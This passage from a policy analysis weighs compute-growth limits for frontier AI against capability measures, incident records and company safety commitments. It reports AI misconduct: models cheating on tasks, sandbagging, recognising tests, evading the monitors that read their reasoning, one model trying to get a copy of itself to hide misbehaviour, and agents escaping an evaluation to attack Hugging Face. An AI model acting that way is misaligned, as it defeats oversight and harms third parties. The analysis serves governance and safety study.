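The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in them as large as the normal difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol could then be anywhere from 5 to 26 hours. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, so a trigger based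 on the trend would be less sensitive to these errors than one based on a single model's horizon. However, METR may have used stronger programmers on the harder tasks, which could bias the trend. ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

Multiplying the time a task takes people by a given factor also doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results for 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An authority that cut growth by a fixed amount for each tenfold rise in time horizon would have reacted too strongly to the first jump or too weakly to the second.

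A larger question is whether such tasks resemble the work that motivates a slowdown rule. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's suite on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially at some kinds of work but were weaker where success takes judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

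Figures from inside companies are lower still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real internal tasks that their models complete 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the models' favour, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist could be up to ten times faster. Even so, the same model could be far above a threshold on benchmark tasks and far below it on real work, so the authority has to decide which kind of task its threshold refers to.

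The trigger rule also has to settle whom uncertainty counts against. If the trigger uses the central estimate, a noisy test favors no one in particular. If it uses the upper end of the interval, an imprecise result counts against the developer, who then has a reason to help evaluators measure its model precisely. Using the upper end, GPT-5.6 Sol would have reached the 40-hour threshold even on the lowest reading of its results, and it would have passed all three thresholds if METR had discarded the cheating attempts.

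### Measures of automated AI research

Time horizons are an indirect measure of a more specific risk, that AI will speed up AI development until safety work cannot keep pace. Anthropic has published a direct measure. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. The figure is self-reported and based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

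An authority that had set a trigger at 25% would have acted in August, on a margin of one percentage point. That margin would be hard to check by hand. If independent reviewers rated a random sample of 400 pieces of work and found Claude leading 26% of them, the true share could be between about 22% and 30%. A company could also change the result by changing the model that does the rating, so the rule would need to require the same rating model each time or have people check the model at each use.

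Anthropic's safety policy has a different early warning, a test for whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. In August the company said publicly that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but also called exceeding two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the main indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

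METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the later models and concludes that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

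Whether a speed-up of 1.9 times trips a twofold trigger depends partly on whether the rule counts only AI's contribution. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, with significant uncertainty, and is confident that training compute was not scaling up any faster. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If AI accounts for all of the extra 0.9, the speed-up from AI is 1.9 times. If it accounts for 60%, the speed-up from AI is about 1.5 times, which is further below the trigger.

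An authority would also have to choose a baseline. The pace of progress on Epoch AI's index had already more than doubled when reasoning models appeared, before Anthropic's acceleration began. The authority would have to write the baseline into the rule and not update it, because a baseline that rises with progress makes every later doubling harder to reach.

Staff estimates are much higher and much less reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated, in informal polls and interviews, that they were about 12 times as productive on average. That can be consistent with a twofold speed-up overall, if the 12-fold gain applied to 55% of the work and the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, took as long as before. But people are poor judges of their own gains.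 METR (2026) reviewed the company's previous risk report in May and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and its framing.

OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to customers. A company that gave its agents more monitoring to do would therefore raise its average with no change in their ability, and a company close to a trigger could lower its average by giving them less.

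| Measure | Latest reading | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads" | 26% in August | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
| Anthropic staff's view of their own productivity | About 12-fold | Staff, in polls and interviews |
| Growth of Anthropic's index scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Anthropic's scores, which METR analysed |
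| Overall pace of Anthropic's progress | About 2 times the earlier rate | METR's judgement from confidential data |
| OpenAI agents' success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 46% in October | OpenAI |

None of these readings is fully independent of the companies. METR had unusually deep access at Anthropic, including about 15 interviews, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. If a public trigger relied on the redacted details, other companies would be expected to accept a slowdown without seeing the evidence for it.

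### Sandbagging and models that recognise tests

All these measures depend on the model performing as well as it can. Sandbagging is performing below true ability on a test, and either the developer or the model can cause it. A developer might train a model to do badly on particular questions, or get a low score without deception by giving the model few attempts and poor tools. A model might hold back if it recognises a test and has learned that a high score leads to restrictions. If high scores trigger a slowdown, everyone who stands to gain from faster growth has an incentive to keep scores low.

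The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* says that sandbagging, where developers make their models underperform on purpose, "seems likely to be detectable" in two ways. Evaluators could train the model further on AI research tasks, which should bring out an ability it already has. Automated auditors could also read all of a company's research records for signs that it had trained a model to underperform.

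This argument is reasonable when the concern is a dishonest company, because deliberately training a model to hold back leaves records. But it depends on auditors with deep access and on reliable AI auditors. It is weaker when a model holds back without having been trained to. Further training works best on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and the METR tasks on which models did worst, such as designing an evaluation, have no such answers. An evaluator who sees a poor result on those tasks cannot easily tell whether the model is unable or unwilling to do them.

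The evidence from OpenAI's models is discouraging. GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising evaluations and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. These findings about GPT-6.2 Astra come from OpenAI's November system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The results show what the models can do, but do not establish that either has sandbagged a real test.

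A model that mentions tests less often is not necessarily reassuring. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol said it was being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI itself cautioned, Transformer notes, that the model may simply have stopped saying so. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving openly and OpenAI noticing. It wrote that it could become more worried about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that tests before release cannot settle whether a model has done so without deep access to a company's internal systems.

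A growth rule should treat high and low scores differently. Barring cheating, a high score is good evidence of ability, because a model is unlikely to succeed by accident at work it cannot do. An authority should not raise the compute allowance because of a low score, which is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### The Hugging Face incident and the delay before a response

A real-world accident does not depend on a model cooperating with testers, but somebody still has to notice it and trace it to a developer. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, shows how long that can take. The dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and from reports by Fortune and Axios.

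| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 11 to 13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | 9 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training | 38 |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research publish their findings | 46 |

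The victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents had carried it out. A rule with one allowance for the whole industry could have responded on day 5, while a rule with a separate allowance for each company would have had to wait until at least day 9 and then rely on OpenAI to share its findings. If the authority had required an independent account, it would have waited until day 46, the date METR's *Featured Research* page gives for its investigation.

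In 46 days, training compute grows by about 22% at the industry's unrestricted pace and by 12% under an allowance of 0.4 OOM a year. A 46-day delay is tolerable for a yearly limit, but long if the danger lies in agents that are already running. Capability evidence took longer to arrive. On 5 November, METR published its view of the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. Over that time, compute at the unrestricted pace would have grown by about 65%.

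A brief hold, like the one suited to uncertain signs of acceleration, would shorten the delay. The authority could also backdate any later cut to the day of the incident, so that a slow investigation would not give the company extra growth.

### Severity and near misses

A rule that slows compute growth after incidents needs a severity scale, because cutting growth after every incident would prevent any growth. OpenAI estimated in its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol that the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of OpenAI employees' coding tasks, according to Transformer. At that rate, a company running a million such tasks a month would record about 2,500 events, most of them minor.

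The International Atomic Energy Agency has had a scale for rating the severity of nuclear events since 1990. It runs from 1 to 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as serious as the one below. Ratings depend on harm to people and the environment and on how far a plant's safety layers failed, so an event that hurt nobody can still get a serious rating.

The Hugging Face attack might rank fairly low on lasting harm, but it would rank much higher on loss of control, because METR found in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and OpenAI took nine days to establish that the agents were its own. Loss of control matters more for a limit on growth, because the next model will be more capable and the same lapse could then do far more damage.

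First ratings of incidents are often wrong. Japanese authorities initially rated the March 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4 on the seven-level international scale, then raised it to 5 within a week and to 7 after a month. A trigger based only on the initial rating would have treated one of the worst nuclear accidents in history as a moderate one. If investigators revise an incident's rating up or down, the cut to permitted compute growth should change with it.

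Near misses, in which a safeguard stops a model before it does harm, are harder to classify. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Such an incident shows that the model misbehaves, but also that the monitoring can catch it. Near misses are also valuable because they are far more common than disasters, and an authority that learned only from disasters would have almost no evidence until it was too late.

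### Penalties and the incentive to report

The authority depends on developers to report near misses, and how far a penalty discourages them depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a reported incident costs a company R in growth allowance, a concealed one costs C if it comes to light, and the chance of that is q. A company that cares only about compute will report if

R < q × C

The illustrative growth rule from earlier fails this test because it subtracts 0.4 OOM for a serious incident but never lets the allowance fall below zero. A company with an allowance of 0.4 OOM therefore loses all of it by reporting an incident, and loses no more if it is caught hiding one. Unless discovery is certain, the company does better by hiding the incident. If the chance of discovery is 30% and the penalty for concealment cannot exceed 0.4 OOM, reporting is the better choice only if its penalty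 is below 0.12 OOM.

Charging much more for concealment therefore requires an allowance that can go below zero. The scale below is hypothetical.

| Event | Cut if the company reports it promptly | Cut if others uncover it |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard stops the model before it does harm | 0 | 0.1 OOM |
| The model acts outside its permitted setting and does little damage | 0.1 OOM | 0.4 OOM |
| The model does serious damage, or the company loses control of it for a time | 0.2 OOM | 0.8 OOM |
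| The model causes deaths, or the company cannot stop it | Growth stops until a review ends | Growth stops until a review ends |

In the second and third rows, a developer loses four times as much if it conceals an incident and is discovered as it does if it reports the incident, so it does better to report whenever the chance of discovery is above one in four. The chance is probably higher than that for an attack on another company, because the victim has its own reasons to speak up. It may be much lower for an incident inside the developer's own network. The AI Futures Project recommends interviewing and protecting whistleblowers, and placing auditors inside companies with a privileged employee's access. Both would raise q, which would let the authority keep C within reasonable bounds.

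"Promptly" also needs a definition. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only after the victim had made it public, so a rule that rewarded only the first to disclose would have treated OpenAI as though it had hidden the incident. Measuring the delay from when a company learns of its own role would be fairer, but it would reward companies that made little effort to investigate. The authority could limit that by requiring developers to keep records that would let an investigator determine when they should have known.

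The fourth row includes no leniency for honest reporting, because no authority could let growth continue after an event of that kind. Developers would have a strong motive to hide such an event, so the authority would have to rely on legal duties to report and outside access.

### What aviation did

Aviation had this problem in 1974. On 1 December, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

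The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting programme the following year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, and in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over receiving the reports. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. The FAA generally waives the penalty for a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or pilots with a recent violation on their record.

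In 2001 Denmark passed a law that required air traffic controllers to report incidents but made their reports confidential and free of punishment. Controllers filed about 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide from the Global Aviation Information Network. The law changed several things at once, so the rise cannot be attributed to these protections alone, but it does show that the earlier total had little to do with the number of incidents. An AI authority that treated a rise in reports as a rise in danger, and cut permitted growth in response, would penalise an industry for becoming more honest.

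Aviation's model of anonymized incident reporting fits AI imperfectly. Removing names protects one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are so few frontier AI developers that almost any useful description of an incident would identify the company. Aviation also protects individuals, whereas a cut in permitted compute growth would fall on a company. An AI scheme could still protect individual employees who report, and send near-miss reports to a body that has no say over the compute limit. The authority that sets the limit would then see only the general lessons from near misses, and would act on the serious incidents that companies are legally required to report.

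## How AI companies' own if-then commitments have fared

Since 2023, several AI companies have named dangerous abilities in advance and promised stronger protections, or a halt, if a model came close to having them. Policy researchers call such a promise an if-then commitment. None of the companies promised to limit the growth of its compute, so their record bears only indirectly on compute limits, but it does show what developers do when they come close to meeting a condition they wrote themselves.

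### Karnofsky's example

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and explained it at length a year later. In its general form, according to Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a developer promises that if a model has capability X, protections Y will be in place, and that it will delay deployment or development if they are not ready. (He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

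His detailed example starts from the threat of chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make one, and fewer of them want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would give that knowledge to anyone with access to the model.

The "if" part of an if-then commitment is a tripwire, a capability that calls for action. In Karnofsky's example, a malicious person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months available, but no deep expertise. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky does not specify how much damage counts as catastrophic.

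Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on them is probably far from the tripwire, but a model that does well may or may not be close. Karnofsky therefore proposes that developers leave a buffer by acting once tests suggest that the tripwire is near.

The "then" part has two conditions. The developer may release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. A thief who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not release or even store the model, which in practice means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

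If-then commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about the future can accept the same one. Someone who expects dangerous models soon also expects the protections soon, while someone who thinks such models will never arrive expects the company to spend little on anything beyond testing. But Karnofsky warned that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He hoped that outside auditors and formal standards would follow within a couple of years, and that regulators could then turn the practices that worked into law.

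### How many companies made such promises

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later. The latest full count, in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), is twelve published frameworks. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories, including the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu AI, had published nothing, while IBM and Samsung had published something narrower.

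All twelve documents describe safeguards for released models, but only nine define capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting deployment, and eight give conditions for halting development. Comparing METR's lists shows that only seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had both a capability threshold and a condition for halting development. Nvidia described when it would halt development but defined no capability threshold, while Amazon and xAI defined thresholds but gave no conditions for halting development.

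That count predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. By July the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had judged in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

### Anthropic's precaution in 2025

Anthropic grouped its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. A model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a chemical or biological weapon required ASL-3. ASL-3 meant filters against dangerous requests and security strong enough to stop most thieves from stealing the model.

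Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, with the release of Claude Opus 4, because its staff had concluded that they could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky, who had joined the company that January, explains this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

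The first version of Anthropic's policy relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This put the burden of proof on the company, so an ambiguous result called for safeguards. If the policy had required proof of danger, the ASL-3 protections might still not be in force.

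Anthropic also met the standard partly by narrowing it just before it applied. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the activation, it excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a foreign state from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The earlier text had excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. Anthropic argued that a terrorist was more likely to get help by defeating the filters than by stealing the model, and that few employees could carry out a theft. That argument is reasonable for weapons, but feasibility may also have been a motive. Some staff had believed the company was aiming to withstand theft by its own skilled engineers, a goal Karnofsky thinks was unrealistic in the time available.

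The commitment changed what Anthropic did. Researchers prioritized filters against jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) largely because the policy required them, and many departments had to cooperate to install them. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether the work deserved so much effort. He is not a neutral source, but he openly criticizes other parts of the policy.

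### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, has two thresholds, High and Critical. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases a High model. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, whether or not the company plans to release it.

OpenAI first acted on the biology threshold in 2025. In June it announced that its models were approaching High and described the protections it was preparing. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks for users, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Like Anthropic, it applied the safeguards earlier than a literal reading of its commitment required.

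On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target from a general instruction.

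| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the framework asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | Safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training; kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold | The same |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements | The same |
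| 1 September | Declared that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, in development and before release |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with access to its advanced cyber abilities restricted | The same |

The framework's strictest duties apply to a model that "reaches" Critical. To its credit, OpenAI began to act when it could not rule this out. But the duties cover the dangers of development itself, and Astra had acquired its abilities before the stricter controls existed. Eleven days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra training and evaluation jobs were still on hold because they did not yet meet the new standard.

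OpenAI relied on judgement as well as test scores when it decided that Astra had crossed the threshold. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it built a test from newer flaws. Experts then watched the model break out of a well-defended browser and take full control of an operating system. These published examples cover far fewer than the "many" systems in the threshold's wording. OpenAI chose the interpretation less favourable to itself, and an outsider applying the wording literally might have waited for more evidence.

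There was even less to guide the decision that the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs without safeguards, and Astra in none. Filters and monitors supplement the model's own refusals. The improvements over Sol are large, but the framework sets no threshold for "sufficiently", so the same wording could have justified release at an 80% refusal rate or forbidden it at 95%.

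OpenAI's own leaders made that judgement, on the recommendation of an internal safety group. Astra went on sale 27 days after the first warning. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber work. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work too (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

It is also unclear how much of the delay the framework caused. OpenAI gives both Astra's results and the July attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra had no part, as reasons for slowing down, so some of the pause would probably have happened even without the Critical threshold. During the same weeks, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to suit more capable models.

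### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic said in its first policy that its safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy with version 3.0, which contains no such general pledge.

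The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and publishing regular risk reports. Security against theft by governments moved into the second group. Anthropic also now sets public goals that it will grade itself on but does not treat as binding.

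Two duties to delay remain, and both concern what Anthropic calls highly capable models, which could, for example, compress two years of past AI progress into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it would delay until it could argue strongly that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead. If every competitor with such a model can already make a strong safety argument, Anthropic would delay until it matched them. The first condition would seldom hold, since the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, by Amodei's account. The second fails if even one competitor with such a model can't make a strong safety argument.

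Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite in its announcement. The thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected, and its own uncertainty weakened its public case for action by others. Governments had moved slowly on safety. One company might be unable to provide the protections Anthropic had envisaged for later levels, since researchers at RAND, a policy institute, had found that the highest level of security was not currently achievable without help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argued that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

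Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. His most telling argument was that the old policy discouraged honest assessments of Anthropic's models. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required it to slow or stop unilaterally, a major sacrifice that he thinks would have brought little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove that pressure.

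The same worry applies to any rule with serious consequences, so it is not by itself a reason to remove them. Another remedy is to have someone outside the company make the finding. Karnofsky would reply that a company cannot bind its rivals by appointing an outside judge for itself. That is true, and it is why his 2024 paper looked to regulation in the long run.

Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, give a more independent defence in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Their first reaction was rather negative, because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They later decided that being open about its constraints was better than making a promise the company would not keep. They had doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and the old policy had always contained an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme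 emergency, but from the second version on, it let Anthropic lower its protections if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent measures.

Williams and Freund still regret losing the signal that a pause would have sent, because they think a report of high risk would cause much less alarm. They also worry that other companies will treat the rewrite as permission to weaken their own promises. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, with outside review only in narrow circumstances.

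Other critics focused on trust. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Another post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks whether Anthropic had benefited from people who relied on its promises. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on AI risk, as saying he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader asked where he had said beforehand that the policy was empty. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. The Future of Life Institute urged the company to reverse course on version 3.0.

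Karnofsky also wrote that he did not believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Events later in 2026 only partly support his view. Acting alone amid intense competition, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. But no formula in either company's framework set those dates, and Anthropic had already removed its general duty to delay.

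### Whether such commitments only react

One criticism of if-then commitments is that they take effect only after evidence of danger arrives, when it may be late. During the 2024 debate over California's AI bill SB 1047, an article in Transformer presented this as their strength, because companies face few burdens until a model shows a dangerous ability and then act on that ability without waiting for a disaster. The article added that agreeing on the response beforehand saves the time a legislature would need to write one afterwards, which it estimated at perhaps two years.

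That defence works only if the warning comes early enough for the company to prepare. Anthropic's filters are the best example of success, because the company built them before it reached ASL-3. Astra went less well, because OpenAI learned within days that it might have a Critical model, then spent weeks moving its research into more secure systems.

The attack on Hugging Face exposed another gap in company frameworks. Many of the safeguards they require protect the public from customers who misuse a released model, and these do little when the danger comes from the model during research. OpenAI concluded from later testing that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. But its agents were running in an internal evaluation, where the company was not monitoring every job that used tools.

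A buffer can make a commitment less reactive. The first version of Anthropic's policy set a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the models it tested and the dangerous level. At an industry pace of 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, sixfold growth takes about eight months. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed figure because the science of evaluation could not yet support a precise one. It kept a rule to reassess its models after a fourfold rise in effective compute, which takes about six months at the same pace, or after six months' worth of improvements made after pretraining.

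Eight months would have been enough for the work OpenAI did on Astra. But one company could not specify a reliable buffer for its own models, which suggests that an authority would find it hard to set one for every company's models.

### Conditions people might have written in 2020

The short online essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines that people in 2020 would have written commitments to pause if a model appeared deceptive or pretended to share its developer's goals, broke out of containment in a toy experiment, or showed some ability to act on its own. Models have since done all of these things, or nearly, and development has continued. The essay proposes that companies act as though they had made those commitments, and pause until safety researchers agree on a response and the companies have fully implemented it.

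The obvious weakness of these conditions is that they were chosen in hindsight, with knowledge of what models had done since 2020. Nobody had to defend them at the time. Most commercial coding assistants now meet the last condition. A pause triggered by it would have come when models were far from dangerous and, by Calero's reasoning about the critical window, would have produced little useful safety research. Waiting for safety researchers to agree could also go on indefinitely.

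The essay anticipates a dispute over whether models have met the conditions, and argues that a system needs restricting once it looks potentially dangerous, even if the danger is not certain. Anthropic's affirmative case rests on the same idea. The containment condition has become harder to dismiss since OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment to attack Hugging Face. The incident led to a pause, but only of part of one developer's work and only for weeks.

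Conditions that companies really wrote are better evidence than imagined ones, and several of them changed before they could have much effect.

| Condition | Promised response | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: a model can copy itself and survive on its own | A higher safety standard | In October 2024 Anthropic made this a checkpoint that prompts more tests, having decided that the ability did not warrant ASL-3 |
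| Anthropic, 2025: a model can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher | A written case that the risks were acceptable | In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a single, much higher threshold |
| Anthropic: a model can help a novice make a chemical or biological weapon | ASL-3 | Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 as a precaution, after narrowing its security standard |
| OpenAI: a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity | Safeguards during development and before release | OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, paused some work and released the model 27 days after its first warning |

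The first change may have been a correction, since Anthropic had set the threshold early to have something in place while it learned more about the threat. The second is harder to excuse that way, because Anthropic's own ratings showed Claude leading a fast-growing share of its research during 2026, when an early warning about automation would have been useful. In both cases, Anthropic itself decided that a condition that would have constrained it was the wrong one. An outsider cannot tell from the text alone whether it did so because it had learned more or because the change was convenient.

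### What follows for a binding compute limit

Companies have accepted far less disruption than a compute limit would impose. At the industry's pace of 0.7 OOM a year, training compute grows by about 6% in two weeks and 20% in six. To keep growth to 0.2 OOM a year, a developer growing at that pace would have to stop increasing its training compute for about eight and a half months of every twelve. Even this comparison overstates what the companies gave up, because OpenAI paused only some of its training and could use its chips for other work.

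The safeguards also used compute. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers, so the same chips can do about 17% less of the monitored work, a loss of 0.08 OOM. A company might accept such a loss each time it neared a threshold and still oppose a rule that cut its compute growth by 0.5 OOM every year.

The record also suggests putting the burden of proof on developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both acted under uncertainty, and Anthropic's policy required it to show that a model was far from danger. Evidence about biological weapons stayed ambiguous for at least nine months after ASL-3 began. Anthropic found that by the time a long laboratory study ended, more powerful models were already available. An authority that could cut growth only after proving danger might therefore never cut it. One that grants growth only on evidence of safety would avoid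 this problem, but it would hold back some developers whose models are harmless.

A binding limit that all companies shared would remove part of the pressure Karnofsky described, because a company that declared a dangerous result would not give its rivals an advantage. If each company had its own allowance, that pressure would return in full.

The company record cannot show how developers would behave under a law tying compute growth to safety milestones. Companies chose the conditions and tests in their own commitments and could rewrite both. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. A company facing a legal prohibition might comply more faithfully than it did with its own promises, or it might put more effort into hiding results. No developer has tried a commitment that allows faster compute growth in exchange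 for safety evidence, so the record also cannot show whether that reward would work.

California has since made such commitments partly binding. Its Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the text METR quotes. Ignoring the framework is therefore unlawful, but the developer still writes it and can weaken its commitments before a model triggers them.

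## Automatic triggers or discretionary review

AI companies could rewrite their commitments because the same people set the conditions, judged the evidence and chose the response. A law would take some of those decisions away from the companies, but legislators would still have to decide how much judgement to leave to officials. With an automatic trigger, a formula fixes the response in advance. In the worked illustration, a certified serious incident cuts the growth allowance by 0.4 OOM, even if officials think the cut is unwise. With discretionary review, a body studies the incident and sets the allowance it thinks right.

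### How long a decision takes

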